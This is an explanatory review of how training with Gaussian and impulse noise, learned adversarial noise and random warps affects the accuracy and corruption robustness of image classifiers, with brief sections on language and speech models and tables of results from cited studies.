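The ResNet50 results on corrupted ImageNet photographs deserve less weight because the network was unusually inaccurate on them to begin with. It misclassified 79.1% of photographs even when only their brightness had changed, and its average error was 89.1%. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had an average error of at most 76.7%, since its error averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, which cannot exceed 100%. An improvement of one or two points in such an inaccurate network may not carry over to a standard ResNet50.

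ResNet50 gained more from impulse noise, and the ViT gained more from Gaussian noise. Wiemann and colleagues attribute this to how each network processes images. Convolutional filters can rely on details of a few pixels, which impulse noise destroys. A ViT tends to rely on faint patterns across the whole image, which Gaussian noise masks. The WideResNet, also convolutional, fits this explanation only in part. With all five training methods, impulse noise gave it a slightly lower clean error than Gaussian noise but a higher corruption error.

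### What noise adds to stronger methods

AugMix, one of the four other methods, blends several altered versions of each training image. On CIFAR-100, AugMix alone reduced the corruption error from 52.6% to 36.9%, about three times the reduction from Gaussian noise alone. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered the error to 35.3%, and adding impulse noise lowered it to 36.5%. AugMix therefore already provides most of the benefit that noise has on corrupted images.

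On clean images, the benefit of noise overlaps less with that of AugMix. Impulse noise lowered the clean error by 0.9 points without AugMix and by the same amount with it (from 25.2% to 24.3%). On ImageNet, the largest gains from adding noise to AugMix were 0.5 points for ResNet50 and 0.3 for the ViT.

Noise is also not the strongest remedy for overfitting. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the network's weights during training instead of its inputs, lowered the ViT's clean error from 20.1% to 17.5%. Gaussian noise alone lowered it to 19.5%, and using both methods lowered it by 0.1 points more than sharpness-aware minimisation alone.

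### When to add the noise

Wiemann and colleagues compared seven training schedules for the WideResNet, using heavy impulse noise that had a 0.65 probability of replacing each value. The schedules included clean images only, noisy images only, noise that gradually faded, and single switches from clean to noisy or from noisy to clean. An interleaved schedule, with ten clean epochs followed by five noisy ones, ended with the highest accuracy on both clean and noisy test images. The robustness gained from noise only early in training faded later, while networks given noise only late did poorly on clean images.

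They suggest that each noisy phase moves the network out of solutions that overfit the training images, and that the clean phases then restore fine detail. None of the seven schedules mixes clean and noisy images within each batch, as Rusak and colleagues do, so the comparison does not isolate this effect. A steady mixture with the same total amount of noise might work just as well.

Wiemann and colleagues also varied the number of clean epochs between single noisy ones. Each cell gives the error on clean images, then on corrupted images:

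| Clean epochs between noisy ones | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise in every epoch) | 43.4% / 50.7% | 42.0% / 56.0% |
| 1 | 28.3% / 42.3% | 25.3% / 48.8% |
| 2 | 26.0% / 43.9% | 25.3% / 49.0% |
| 5 | 25.0% / 46.3% | 24.9% / 50.4% |
| 10 | 24.9% / 47.5% | 25.4% / 51.3% |
| 20 | 25.5% / 50.6% | 25.5% / 51.8% |
| No noise | 25.7% / 52.6% | 25.7% / 52.6% |

The best spacing between noisy epochs depends on the aim. Adding Gaussian noise in every second epoch gave the lowest corruption error in the table but raised the clean error by 2.6 points. With 20 clean epochs between noisy ones, the noise had little effect on the clean error.

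Leaving out the rescaling has a similar effect to adding noise more often. With Gaussian noise, it raised the clean error from 24.9% to 27.6%, which is worse than training without noise, and lowered the corruption error from 47.5% to 43.1%. With impulse noise, the clean error rose from 24.9% to 26.0% and the corruption error fell from 49.3% to 47.2%. The gain on clean images thus depends on keeping the noisy updates small, which makes the network somewhat less robust to corruption.

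### Too much noise causes underfitting

A network underfits when it fails to learn useful patterns. The clean errors of 43.4% and 42.0% under constant noise are extreme cases of underfitting. With impulse noise, even the error on corrupted images was higher than without noise, so the network gained no robustness.

Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 image classifier on ImageNet with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise and then tested it on clean images. They also measured training accuracy, which shows the effect on overfitting more directly.

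| Noise in training (σ) | Accuracy on clean training images | Accuracy on clean test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 75.9% | 15.6 points |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 14.7 points |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 13.5 points |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 12.2 points |

Every level of noise made the network less accurate on test images. Noise also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual symptom of overfitting, but only because training accuracy fell faster than test accuracy. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that noise training has worked.

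A network can also become tuned to one noise level. In a CIFAR-sized image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 combines 3,072 independent draws, so its total size varies little. Before clipping, almost all noisy copies lie at an L2 distance of about 5.3 to 5.8 from the original. If a recipe uses this noise alone, the network never trains on the clean image or on copies with half as much noise, which lie about 2.8 away, so its accuracy on them depends on how well it extrapolates. In Wiemann and colleagues' runs, clean accuracy dropped sharply at the start of each noisy phase before it recovered. Keeping some images clean, or drawing σ at random as Ford and colleagues do, adds training examples at the missing distances.

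Including a small share of noisy images in training can be enough to make a network robust to the same noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images degraded, and repeated each setting ten times. Without noise in training, the network classified about 25% of test images correctly when impulse noise corrupted a fifth of their pixels. With 10% to 20% noisy training images, it reached about 91%.

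They describe noise as a regulariser but report no gain on clean images. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% with mild impulse noise and fell to about 91% with strong impulse noise. Strong Gaussian noise and strong blur also lowered it, and the drop grew with the share of degraded images. Wiemann and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect the harder task, because with a tenth as many training images per class there is more overfitting to correct.

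### Networks can memorise through the noise

Fresh noise in every epoch does not stop a network from memorising its training images. Ford and colleagues trained a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.15. With the same noise added, it classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images. At σ = 0.025 the figures were 100% and 94.8%, and at σ = 0.25 they were 99.4% and 62.2%. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore grew from about 5 points at the weakest of these noise levels to 37 at the strongest.

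The network had never received those exact noisy copies before, so it must have learned to recognise the individual photographs through the noise. This is possible because the noise moves an image very little in any one direction. If two training images differ by an L2 distance of 3, or about 0.05 per pixel value, a boundary halfway between them is 1.5 from each. The noise vector is long, but it is spread over 3,072 directions, and its standard deviation along the line between the two images is only 0.15. The noise would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean to carry one image across the boundary. The clouds of noisy copies therefore hardly overlap, and a flexible enough network can give each cloud its own label, even if that label is wrong.

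Test images lie outside these clouds. Noise also hides some of the detail the network needs to classify them, which explains part of the fall in test accuracy. The network still fit almost every training image, as its training accuracy shows.

### Text and speech

Noise also delays overfitting in language models but doesn't prevent it. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens (words or parts of words), about a fortieth of the usual amount of text for a model that size. Their noise, which resembles impulse noise, replaces randomly chosen input tokens with random ones, while the model still has to predict the original text.

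All of Chen and colleagues' runs eventually overfitted. Without noise, the loss on new text reached its minimum of 4.015 after 16 epochs and then rose steadily. With 15% of the tokens replaced, the minimum was 3.841, after 28 epochs. This reduction in uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 47 equally likely tokens instead of 55. Replacing only 5% gave a minimum of 3.912, and replacing 30% brought diminishing returns. Blanking out 15% of the tokens with a special marker gave a minimum of 3.910. Chen and colleagues suggest that replacement makes training more useful because a wrong but plausible token is harder to spot than an obvious gap.

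Researchers can also add noise to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%.

NEFTune helped much less in later tests with fixed correct answers. In *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), a model trained on 500 question-answering examples matched the correct answer exactly 55.0% of the time with or without NEFTune. Its partial-credit score was 69.6 with NEFTune and 69.8 without. On questions about tweets, with 200 training examples, NEFTune raised the partial-credit score from 65.5 to 66.9, but scores varied by more than a point between runs. The paper's proposed adversarial training method raised exact matches on the first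 task to 57.8%.

*Where Words Begin and End* (2026) describes a speech model that locates word boundaries in recordings. During training, a share of the clips went through simulated telephone channels, half of them with added white noise. Degrading half of the clips greatly reduced errors on telephone-quality speech and left accuracy on clean speech essentially unchanged, as did degrading up to 75%. Accuracy on clean speech fell only when every clip was degraded, with the average error on TIMIT, a standard collection of recordings, rising from 10.5 to 11.0 milliseconds. As with images, keeping some training examples clean prevented this loss of accuracy.

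*Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) reports a much larger benefit on ordinary test recordings. The small "base" version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, got 34.38% of Pashto words wrong after fine-tuning on unaltered recordings. With random speed changes and added noise, and otherwise matched settings, it got 27.13% wrong. The experiment did not test the speed changes and noise separately, so the noise may account for only a small part of the gain.

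## Does training on one kind of noise help with other corruptions?

Training with moderate Gaussian noise makes an image classifier much more accurate on other kinds of noise. It usually adds a few percentage points of accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions taken together, but can lower accuracy on fog and low contrast. Early studies reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they used very different amounts of noise, kept different shares of the training images clean and tested on different versions of the same pictures.

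### Three experiments with conflicting results

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training on one distortion barely helped networks with others. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, and each network beat human participants on the distortion it had trained on.

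A network trained on impulse noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount from a fixed range. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. Training on a wider mixture hardly helped. Networks trained on eight distortions handled all eight well but classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly with the one noise type left out of training. A network trained on that noise type scored above 70%.

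Ford and colleagues found a modest benefit a year later. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, drawing σ between 0 and 0.4, and tested it on ImageNet-C corruptions applied in memory, without first saving the images as compressed JPEG files. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. The average excludes Gaussian noise but includes impulse noise and shot noise, the grain in pictures taken in poor light.

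The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise and from 26.4% to 39.4% on glass blur, which imitates frosted glass. It fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on reduced contrast. Most of the loss came from the severe levels. With the mildest contrast reduction, accuracy fell by less than two points, but with the second most severe it fell from 30.7% to 17.3%.

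Rusak and colleagues obtained a larger gain. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs, adding noise to half of each batch, and found that σ = 0.5 worked best. On the published JPEG files, average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% over all 15 corruptions, and from 42.3% to 47.1% over the 12 that were not noise. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after).

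They also trained a network with speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter parts of the picture and is not among the 15 test corruptions. This network's accuracy on impulse noise was 49%, compared with 24% for the original network. Training on one kind of noise can therefore improve accuracy on another, contrary to what the 2018 experiment seemed to show.

### Which differences in design matter

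The two studies differ most obviously in the strength of their distortions. Geirhos and colleagues drew the share of pixels hit by impulse noise from eight levels of up to 95%, and they added uniform noise to grey images whose contrast had been cut to 30%. Rusak and colleagues point out that these distortions were far more severe than their own. A network trained to recognize objects under so much noise may come to depend on the exact statistics of that noise.

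An experiment with milder distortions supports this explanation. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all but one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, and tested them on the one left out. When that was impulse noise, accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% after ordinary training. The comparison with the 2018 result is not exact, because the training mixture still contained other kinds of noise, such as shot and speckle.

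The share of clean images in training also matters. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% without training noise, 46.7% with noise on every training image and 55.2% with noise on half of them. They attribute the difference to "σ-overfitting", in which a network becomes tuned to the one noise level (σ) used in training. When every image was noisy, the best σ they tried was the smallest, 0.001, and even that was slightly worse than no noise. Keeping half the images clean reduced the problem, but accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 83.8%.

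Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, found the same narrow tuning on 200 ImageNet classes. They compared noise training with a method that computes the classification loss on the clean image only and adds a penalty if the prediction changes on a noisy copy. Noise training without clean images did better than this method around a noise level of σ = 0.05 and worse at other levels. Including clean images made the performance of noise training less erratic but lowered its peak performance.

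Neither explanation fully accounts for the gap between Ford and colleagues' result and Rusak and colleagues', because drawing σ at random already exposes a network to many noise levels. Rusak and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with Inception v3 and σ = 0.4. The averages below are calculated from the two papers' accuracies on each corruption, before and after noise training.

| Experiment with Inception v3 | Noise corruptions | Other corruptions |
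|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, in memory | 39.0% → 67.1% | 46.4% → 49.4% |
| Ford and colleagues, JPEG files | 35.2% → 38.9% | 39.4% → 43.4% |
| Rusak and colleagues, JPEG files | 40.3% → 59.9% | 42.0% → 46.9% |

The first row lacks motion blur, snow and frost, which Ford and colleagues could not apply in memory for technical reasons.

The two groups report similar gains on corruptions other than noise, between 3 and 5 points in every row. Their results differ widely on the noise corruptions in the JPEG files. Compression changes the noise in ways people can hardly notice, but it cut the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' network on the most severe Gaussian noise from 57% to 10%. Rusak and colleagues' network did much better on the same files, although it was also trained on uncompressed noise.

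Their recipe differs in starting from a pretrained network, keeping half of each batch clean and using a single σ, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these made the difference. Starting from a pretrained network probably contributed, because Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 with noise from scratch. Using a single σ also helped somewhat on corruptions other than noise, giving 47.1% accuracy, compared with 45.2% when σ was drawn from five values between 0.08 and 0.38. They compared noise levels by accuracy on ImageNet-C, so their best figures may be slightly too high.

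### Learning the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise is only one of many possible kinds of random noise. In the same paper, Rusak and colleagues introduced adversarial noise training, in which a second, very small network called the generator searches for the noise that harms the classifier most. The generator has fewer than 1,000 adjustable weights. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The generator takes random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into noise values, applying the same function at every pixel.
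2. The training program scales the noise to a fixed L2 length of 135, which is about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping, and adds it to the images.
3. It adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's average loss.
4. It adjusts the classifier to lower that loss, using batches in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions.

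The program also regularly replaces the generator with a new one trained from scratch, so that the search does not get stuck on one kind of noise.

The noise generator differs from an attack such as PGD, which computes a separate change for each image and coordinates it across all the pixels. The generator receives no information about the image, and it draws the noise at each pixel independently from the same distribution. Training can adjust only that distribution, for instance toward many small changes or a few large ones. The classifier therefore learns to resist a harmful type of random noise, but its accuracy under adversarial attacks remains far below that of an adversarially trained network.

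The learned noise is still much more harmful than Gaussian noise. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median L2 length required to cause an error was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 16.2 for the learned noise. After adversarial noise training, these lengths rose to 136.7 and 95.4.

On ImageNet-C, the method reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 49.4% for Gaussian noise. On the corruptions other than noise, the figures were 47.7% and 47.1%, so most of the advantage was on noise. The advantage also depended on replaying noise from earlier generators. Without this replay, accuracy was 48.9%, slightly lower than with Gaussian noise. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, both methods raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%.

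A variant of the generator can produce small patterns in which neighbouring pixels vary together. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, probably because such patterns resemble snowflakes, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.4%. Combining this variant with training images repainted in the styles of different artworks gave the best result, 52.6%. The image-blending method AugMix reached 48.3% overall, but 50.4% when the noise corruptions were excluded. Outside the noise category, it did better than any method that used noise alone.

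### Fine detail and coarse contrast

Yin and colleagues explain these gains and losses in terms of spatial frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies making up broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies making up fine detail such as edges and texture. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network trained with noise learns to rely on coarse structure. This should improve accuracy on corruptions that alter fine detail but reduce it on those that alter coarse structure, such as fog or reduced contrast.

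Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding single waves of equal L2 norm to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network made many errors except at the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or with adversarial training were far more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. When they added random noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

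In another test, they trained the network without noise but put a filter in front of it to remove fine detail from the images. The filter produced a similar pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence that removing fine detail causes at least part of the effect. The table gives accuracies on selected CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with σ drawn between 0 and 0.1 for the noise-trained network.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Detail filter | AutoAugment |
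|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

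Training with Gaussian noise helped with glass blur but not with motion blur. It raised average accuracy by almost six points but lowered the mean corruption error only from 100 to 98, because that score measures the errors on each corruption relative to those of the ordinary network. It therefore gives great weight to the accuracy lost on fog and contrast, where the ordinary network made few errors.

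The frequency account may also explain why the losses on fog and contrast that Ford and colleagues found after noise training almost disappeared on the JPEG files. Compression nearly closed the gap on fog by lowering the ordinary network's accuracy from 60.0% to 52.4%, while the noise-trained network's fell only from 54.0% to 52.3%. Compression adds faint, fine-scale flaws, and noise training makes a network less sensitive to such detail.

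But frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise whose average strength matched that of fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure, because the content of photographs is concentrated at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast changes as less straightforward to achieve than robustness to high-frequency corruptions.

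More varied training avoids most of the trade-off. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image alterations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because these occur in the test. It still gave the highest average accuracy in the table and improved on ordinary training for all of the 15 corruptions except pixelation, where accuracy fell by about two points.

### Does adversarial training help with corruptions?

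Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses worst-case changes instead of random noise, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one, and a ResNet-152 scored 35.0%, compared with 45.0%. The ResNet-152's accuracy on fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%, although it improved slightly on snow and pixelation.

Kireev and colleagues argue that such studies used published networks trained against attacks too strong for this purpose. They varied the attack limit and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave about 74.6%, adversarial training with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 gave 73.8%, and a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%. An L2 limit of 0.1 did slightly better, at 83.4%. Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images then tends to fall too.

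The attack limit explains only part of the disagreement. At the usual limit of 8/255, Ford and colleagues measured a gain on CIFAR-10-C, from 76.3% to 80.9%. Kireev and colleagues later found a slight loss at the same limit, and attributed the discrepancy to different networks and training settings. The result also depends on the score used. In Yin and colleagues' results, adversarial training raised average accuracy but worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108.

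On larger images, even carefully tuned adversarial training helped little. With the 100 ImageNet classes, Kireev and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%, while adding Gaussian noise to half the training images raised it to 55.2%. The test favored the noise-trained network because it includes Gaussian noise and similar corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast even at the small limits.

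Notably, even such small changes helped. The best L2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has an L2 length of about 2.8 on images of that size. Kireev and colleagues suggest that adversarial training avoids σ-overfitting because it lowers the highest loss anywhere within the limit, whereas training with Gaussian noise of a fixed strength lowers only the average loss at one distance from the image.

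### Large pretrained models

Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images that already include grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so the models have in effect had unplanned noise training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar corruptions. The models they tested averaged close to or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, where scores have levelled off.

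Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions to test how models cope with something new. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models on images in 16 classes, and had 19 people classify images with the same distortions. The models' accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more from one to another, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that people outperformed standard networks on almost every distortion tested.

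Models that combine vision and language also remain sensitive to corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 84 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image encoder. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, but partly through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. The researchers chose questions on which corruption affects the models' predictions, so their results do not show how often corruption does so in ordinary use.

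Noise training can still improve models pretrained on ImageNet. Wiemann and colleagues (2026) found that occasional noisy epochs made both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer more accurate on ImageNet-C. They also report gains on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet objects, so the benefit extends beyond degraded photographs.

The benefit of training with noise is uncertain for models trained on web-scale collections. Comparing existing models cannot isolate it, because they also differ in training data, size and design. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same web-trained model with and without noise and compare the results on unfamiliar corruptions. The gain would probably be smaller than for ResNet-50, since these models have already learned from many noisy pictures.

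## Training with shifts, rotations and elastic warps

Training on randomly warped images makes a network much more accurate on images with random shifts, rotations or bends. It protects less well against an attacker who searches for the worst warp. Choosing the most harmful of several random warps at each training step usually helps more.

A program warps an image by reading each pixel of the new image from a displaced position in the original. A shift uses the same displacement for every pixel. In a rotation, the displacement grows with distance from the centre. An elastic warp uses displacements that vary smoothly but irregularly across the image.

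The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, a method called bilinear interpolation. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) gives an example in which the new pixel takes its value from a position 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down. The four surrounding pixels have grey levels of 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower row. Interpolating three quarters of the way from left to right gives 6 in the upper row and 8 in the lower row. The new pixel's grey level is halfway between these, at 7.

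### Elastic warps on handwritten digits

Simard and colleagues reasoned that handwriting varies partly because of small uncontrolled movements of the hand muscles. They imitated this variation with elastic warps of MNIST digits, which they had enlarged slightly to 29 by 29 pixels:

1. For every pixel, draw a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement, each between −1 and 1.
2. Smooth the displacements by averaging each one with its neighbours, using bell-curve weights with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Neighbouring pixels then move together.
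3. Multiply the displacements by 34, because smoothing has made them very small.
4. Read the new pixel values from the displaced positions by bilinear interpolation.

With these settings, which gave the best results, the typical displacement is 1.2 to 1.4 pixels in each direction, depending on whether the program also normalises the smoothed displacements. Pixels scatter at random when there is almost no smoothing, but a great deal of smoothing moves them all in nearly the same direction, and the warp becomes a plain shift.

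| Network | Warps in training | Error on MNIST test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 1.6% |
| Fully connected | Shifts, rotations and skews | 1.1% |
| Fully connected | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Convolutional | Elastic | 0.4% |

Elastic warps more than halved the error of the fully connected network, and 0.4% was the best MNIST result known at the time. The improvement from 0.6% to 0.4% is a difference of about 20 of the 10,000 test images. The table has no result for the convolutional network without warps, so it does not show how much that network gained from them in total.

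### Why pixel distance misjudges a warp

Small shifts can produce large L2 distances, and thin stripes are the extreme case. Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, with the pattern continuing beyond the frame. Every pixel switches between black and white, so all 1,024 values change by 1 and the L2 distance is √1024 = 32. This is the largest possible distance between two images of this size, but they look almost the same to a viewer. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would have an L2 length of only about 3.2.

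The distance does not grow steadily with the shift. A half-pixel shift turns the stripes into uniform grey, at a distance of 16 from the original, and a two-pixel shift restores the original exactly. Ordinary images behave similarly but less extremely. In *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) point out that when a figure 8 moves upwards, some pixels switch between black and white several times. They also show a thick, slanted 9 that is closer in L2 distance to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9.

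### Tangent propagation

The penalty that Bishop derived for input noise has a counterpart for warps. Let s(x, a) be the image x after a warp of strength a, such as a rotation by the angle a, with s(x, 0) = x. For a small warp,

s(x, a) ≈ x + aT

where T, the tangent vector, lists how fast each pixel value changes as the warp begins. For a sideways shift, T is large at vertical edges and zero in areas of uniform colour.

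If a is random with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the same expansion as for pixel noise gives

average loss ≈ ½r² + (τ²/2) [ (Σᵢ Tᵢyᵢ)² + r·c ]

Here r is again the residual and yᵢ the slope of the output in input i. The letter c stands for the curvature of the output along the path that the image follows as the warp grows. Part of c arises because the path itself bends. The average of many randomly shifted copies, for example, is a slightly blurred image, not the original. The product r·c drops out under the same conditions as before, which leaves the two penalties

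- for pixel noise: (σ²/2) Σᵢ yᵢ²
- for a random warp: (τ²/2) (Σᵢ Tᵢyᵢ)²

Pixel noise penalises the network's slope equally in all directions, whereas a random warp penalises it only along T, the direction in which the image moves. Sideways shifts, vertical shifts and rotations account for three of the 3,072 independent directions of a CIFAR-10 image. The network can still respond sharply to other changes, including those that distinguish one class from another.

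In the few directions it covers, the warp penalty can be far stronger than the penalty from any usable amount of pixel noise. Suppose a one-pixel shift changes an image by an L2 distance of 5. Random shifts with a standard deviation of half a pixel then penalise the slope along T as heavily as pixel noise with σ = 2.5 would, but noise that strong would make the image unrecognisable.

Leen (1995) established this link between warped examples and a penalty in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*. For very small transformations, the weight of the penalty is the variance of the distortions, as in the formula above. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (2022) obtains the same kind of penalty by expanding the average loss under augmentation.

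Training can also use the penalty directly, without warped copies. Simard, Victorri and colleagues introduced this method, tangent propagation, in *Tangent Prop* (1991). To find the tangent vector T for a rotation, they rotate the image by a tiny angle, subtract the original and divide by the angle. They smooth the image slightly first, because the straight-line approximation soon fails at sharp edges. Penalising horizontal and vertical shifts also covers small diagonal ones, since the tangent vector of a combined movement is a sum of the separate tangent vectors.

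In a test on an artificial function with three flat regions, tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the training set, compared with 8,000 for training on distorted copies. Each pass also took less computation, so the total speedup was about tenfold. Simard and colleagues explain that distorted copies are so similar to the originals that each one adds little information. The weight of tangent propagation's penalty can also be increased freely, while larger distortions may change the correct answer.

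However, tangent propagation constrains the network only very close to each training image, and a rotation by 30 degrees goes far beyond that. Random warps can cover the whole range. The record MNIST result of 2003 came from elastic warps without tangent propagation. Tangent propagation still has some use. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to a network that estimates future rewards from images, and penalises the slope at warped images as well as at the originals.

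### Random rotations and the worst rotation

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much simple shifts and rotations can mislead image classifiers. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet). They filled the empty corners and edges with black pixels.

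This kind of warp has only three settings, so an attacker can try every combination on a grid. Engstrom and colleagues used 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for 775 combinations. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two ways of training on warped images. Random training applies one random warp from the allowed range to each image at each step. Worst-of-ten training draws ten random warps for each image, runs the network on all ten results and trains on the one with the highest loss. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The experiments also included networks trained adversarially against L-infinity changes to pixel values.

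| Data and training | Clean images | Random warp | Worst warp on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial (pixels) | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, random warps | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (pixels) | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random warps | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
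| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random warps | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

These results show how much average and worst-case accuracy can differ. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 61% of randomly warped images correctly, but for nearly every image some allowed warp caused an error. Adversarial training against pixel changes did little to prevent these errors, and on MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable to them. The networks were typical of their time, so the percentages do not describe current models.

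Random training removed most of the problem on MNIST and much of it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points, partly because ordinary ImageNet training already includes random crops, which shift the image content. Without crops in training, worst-case accuracy was 16.5%.

Random training also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by ten points, which is hard to explain. A shortage of upright images in training cannot be the whole reason, because worst-of-ten training draws its warps from the same range and did not lower clean accuracy. Something else may have gone wrong in the random-training run, in which case the advantage of worst-of-ten training on ImageNet is smaller than the table shows. On CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracies are close, the advantage is still ten points.

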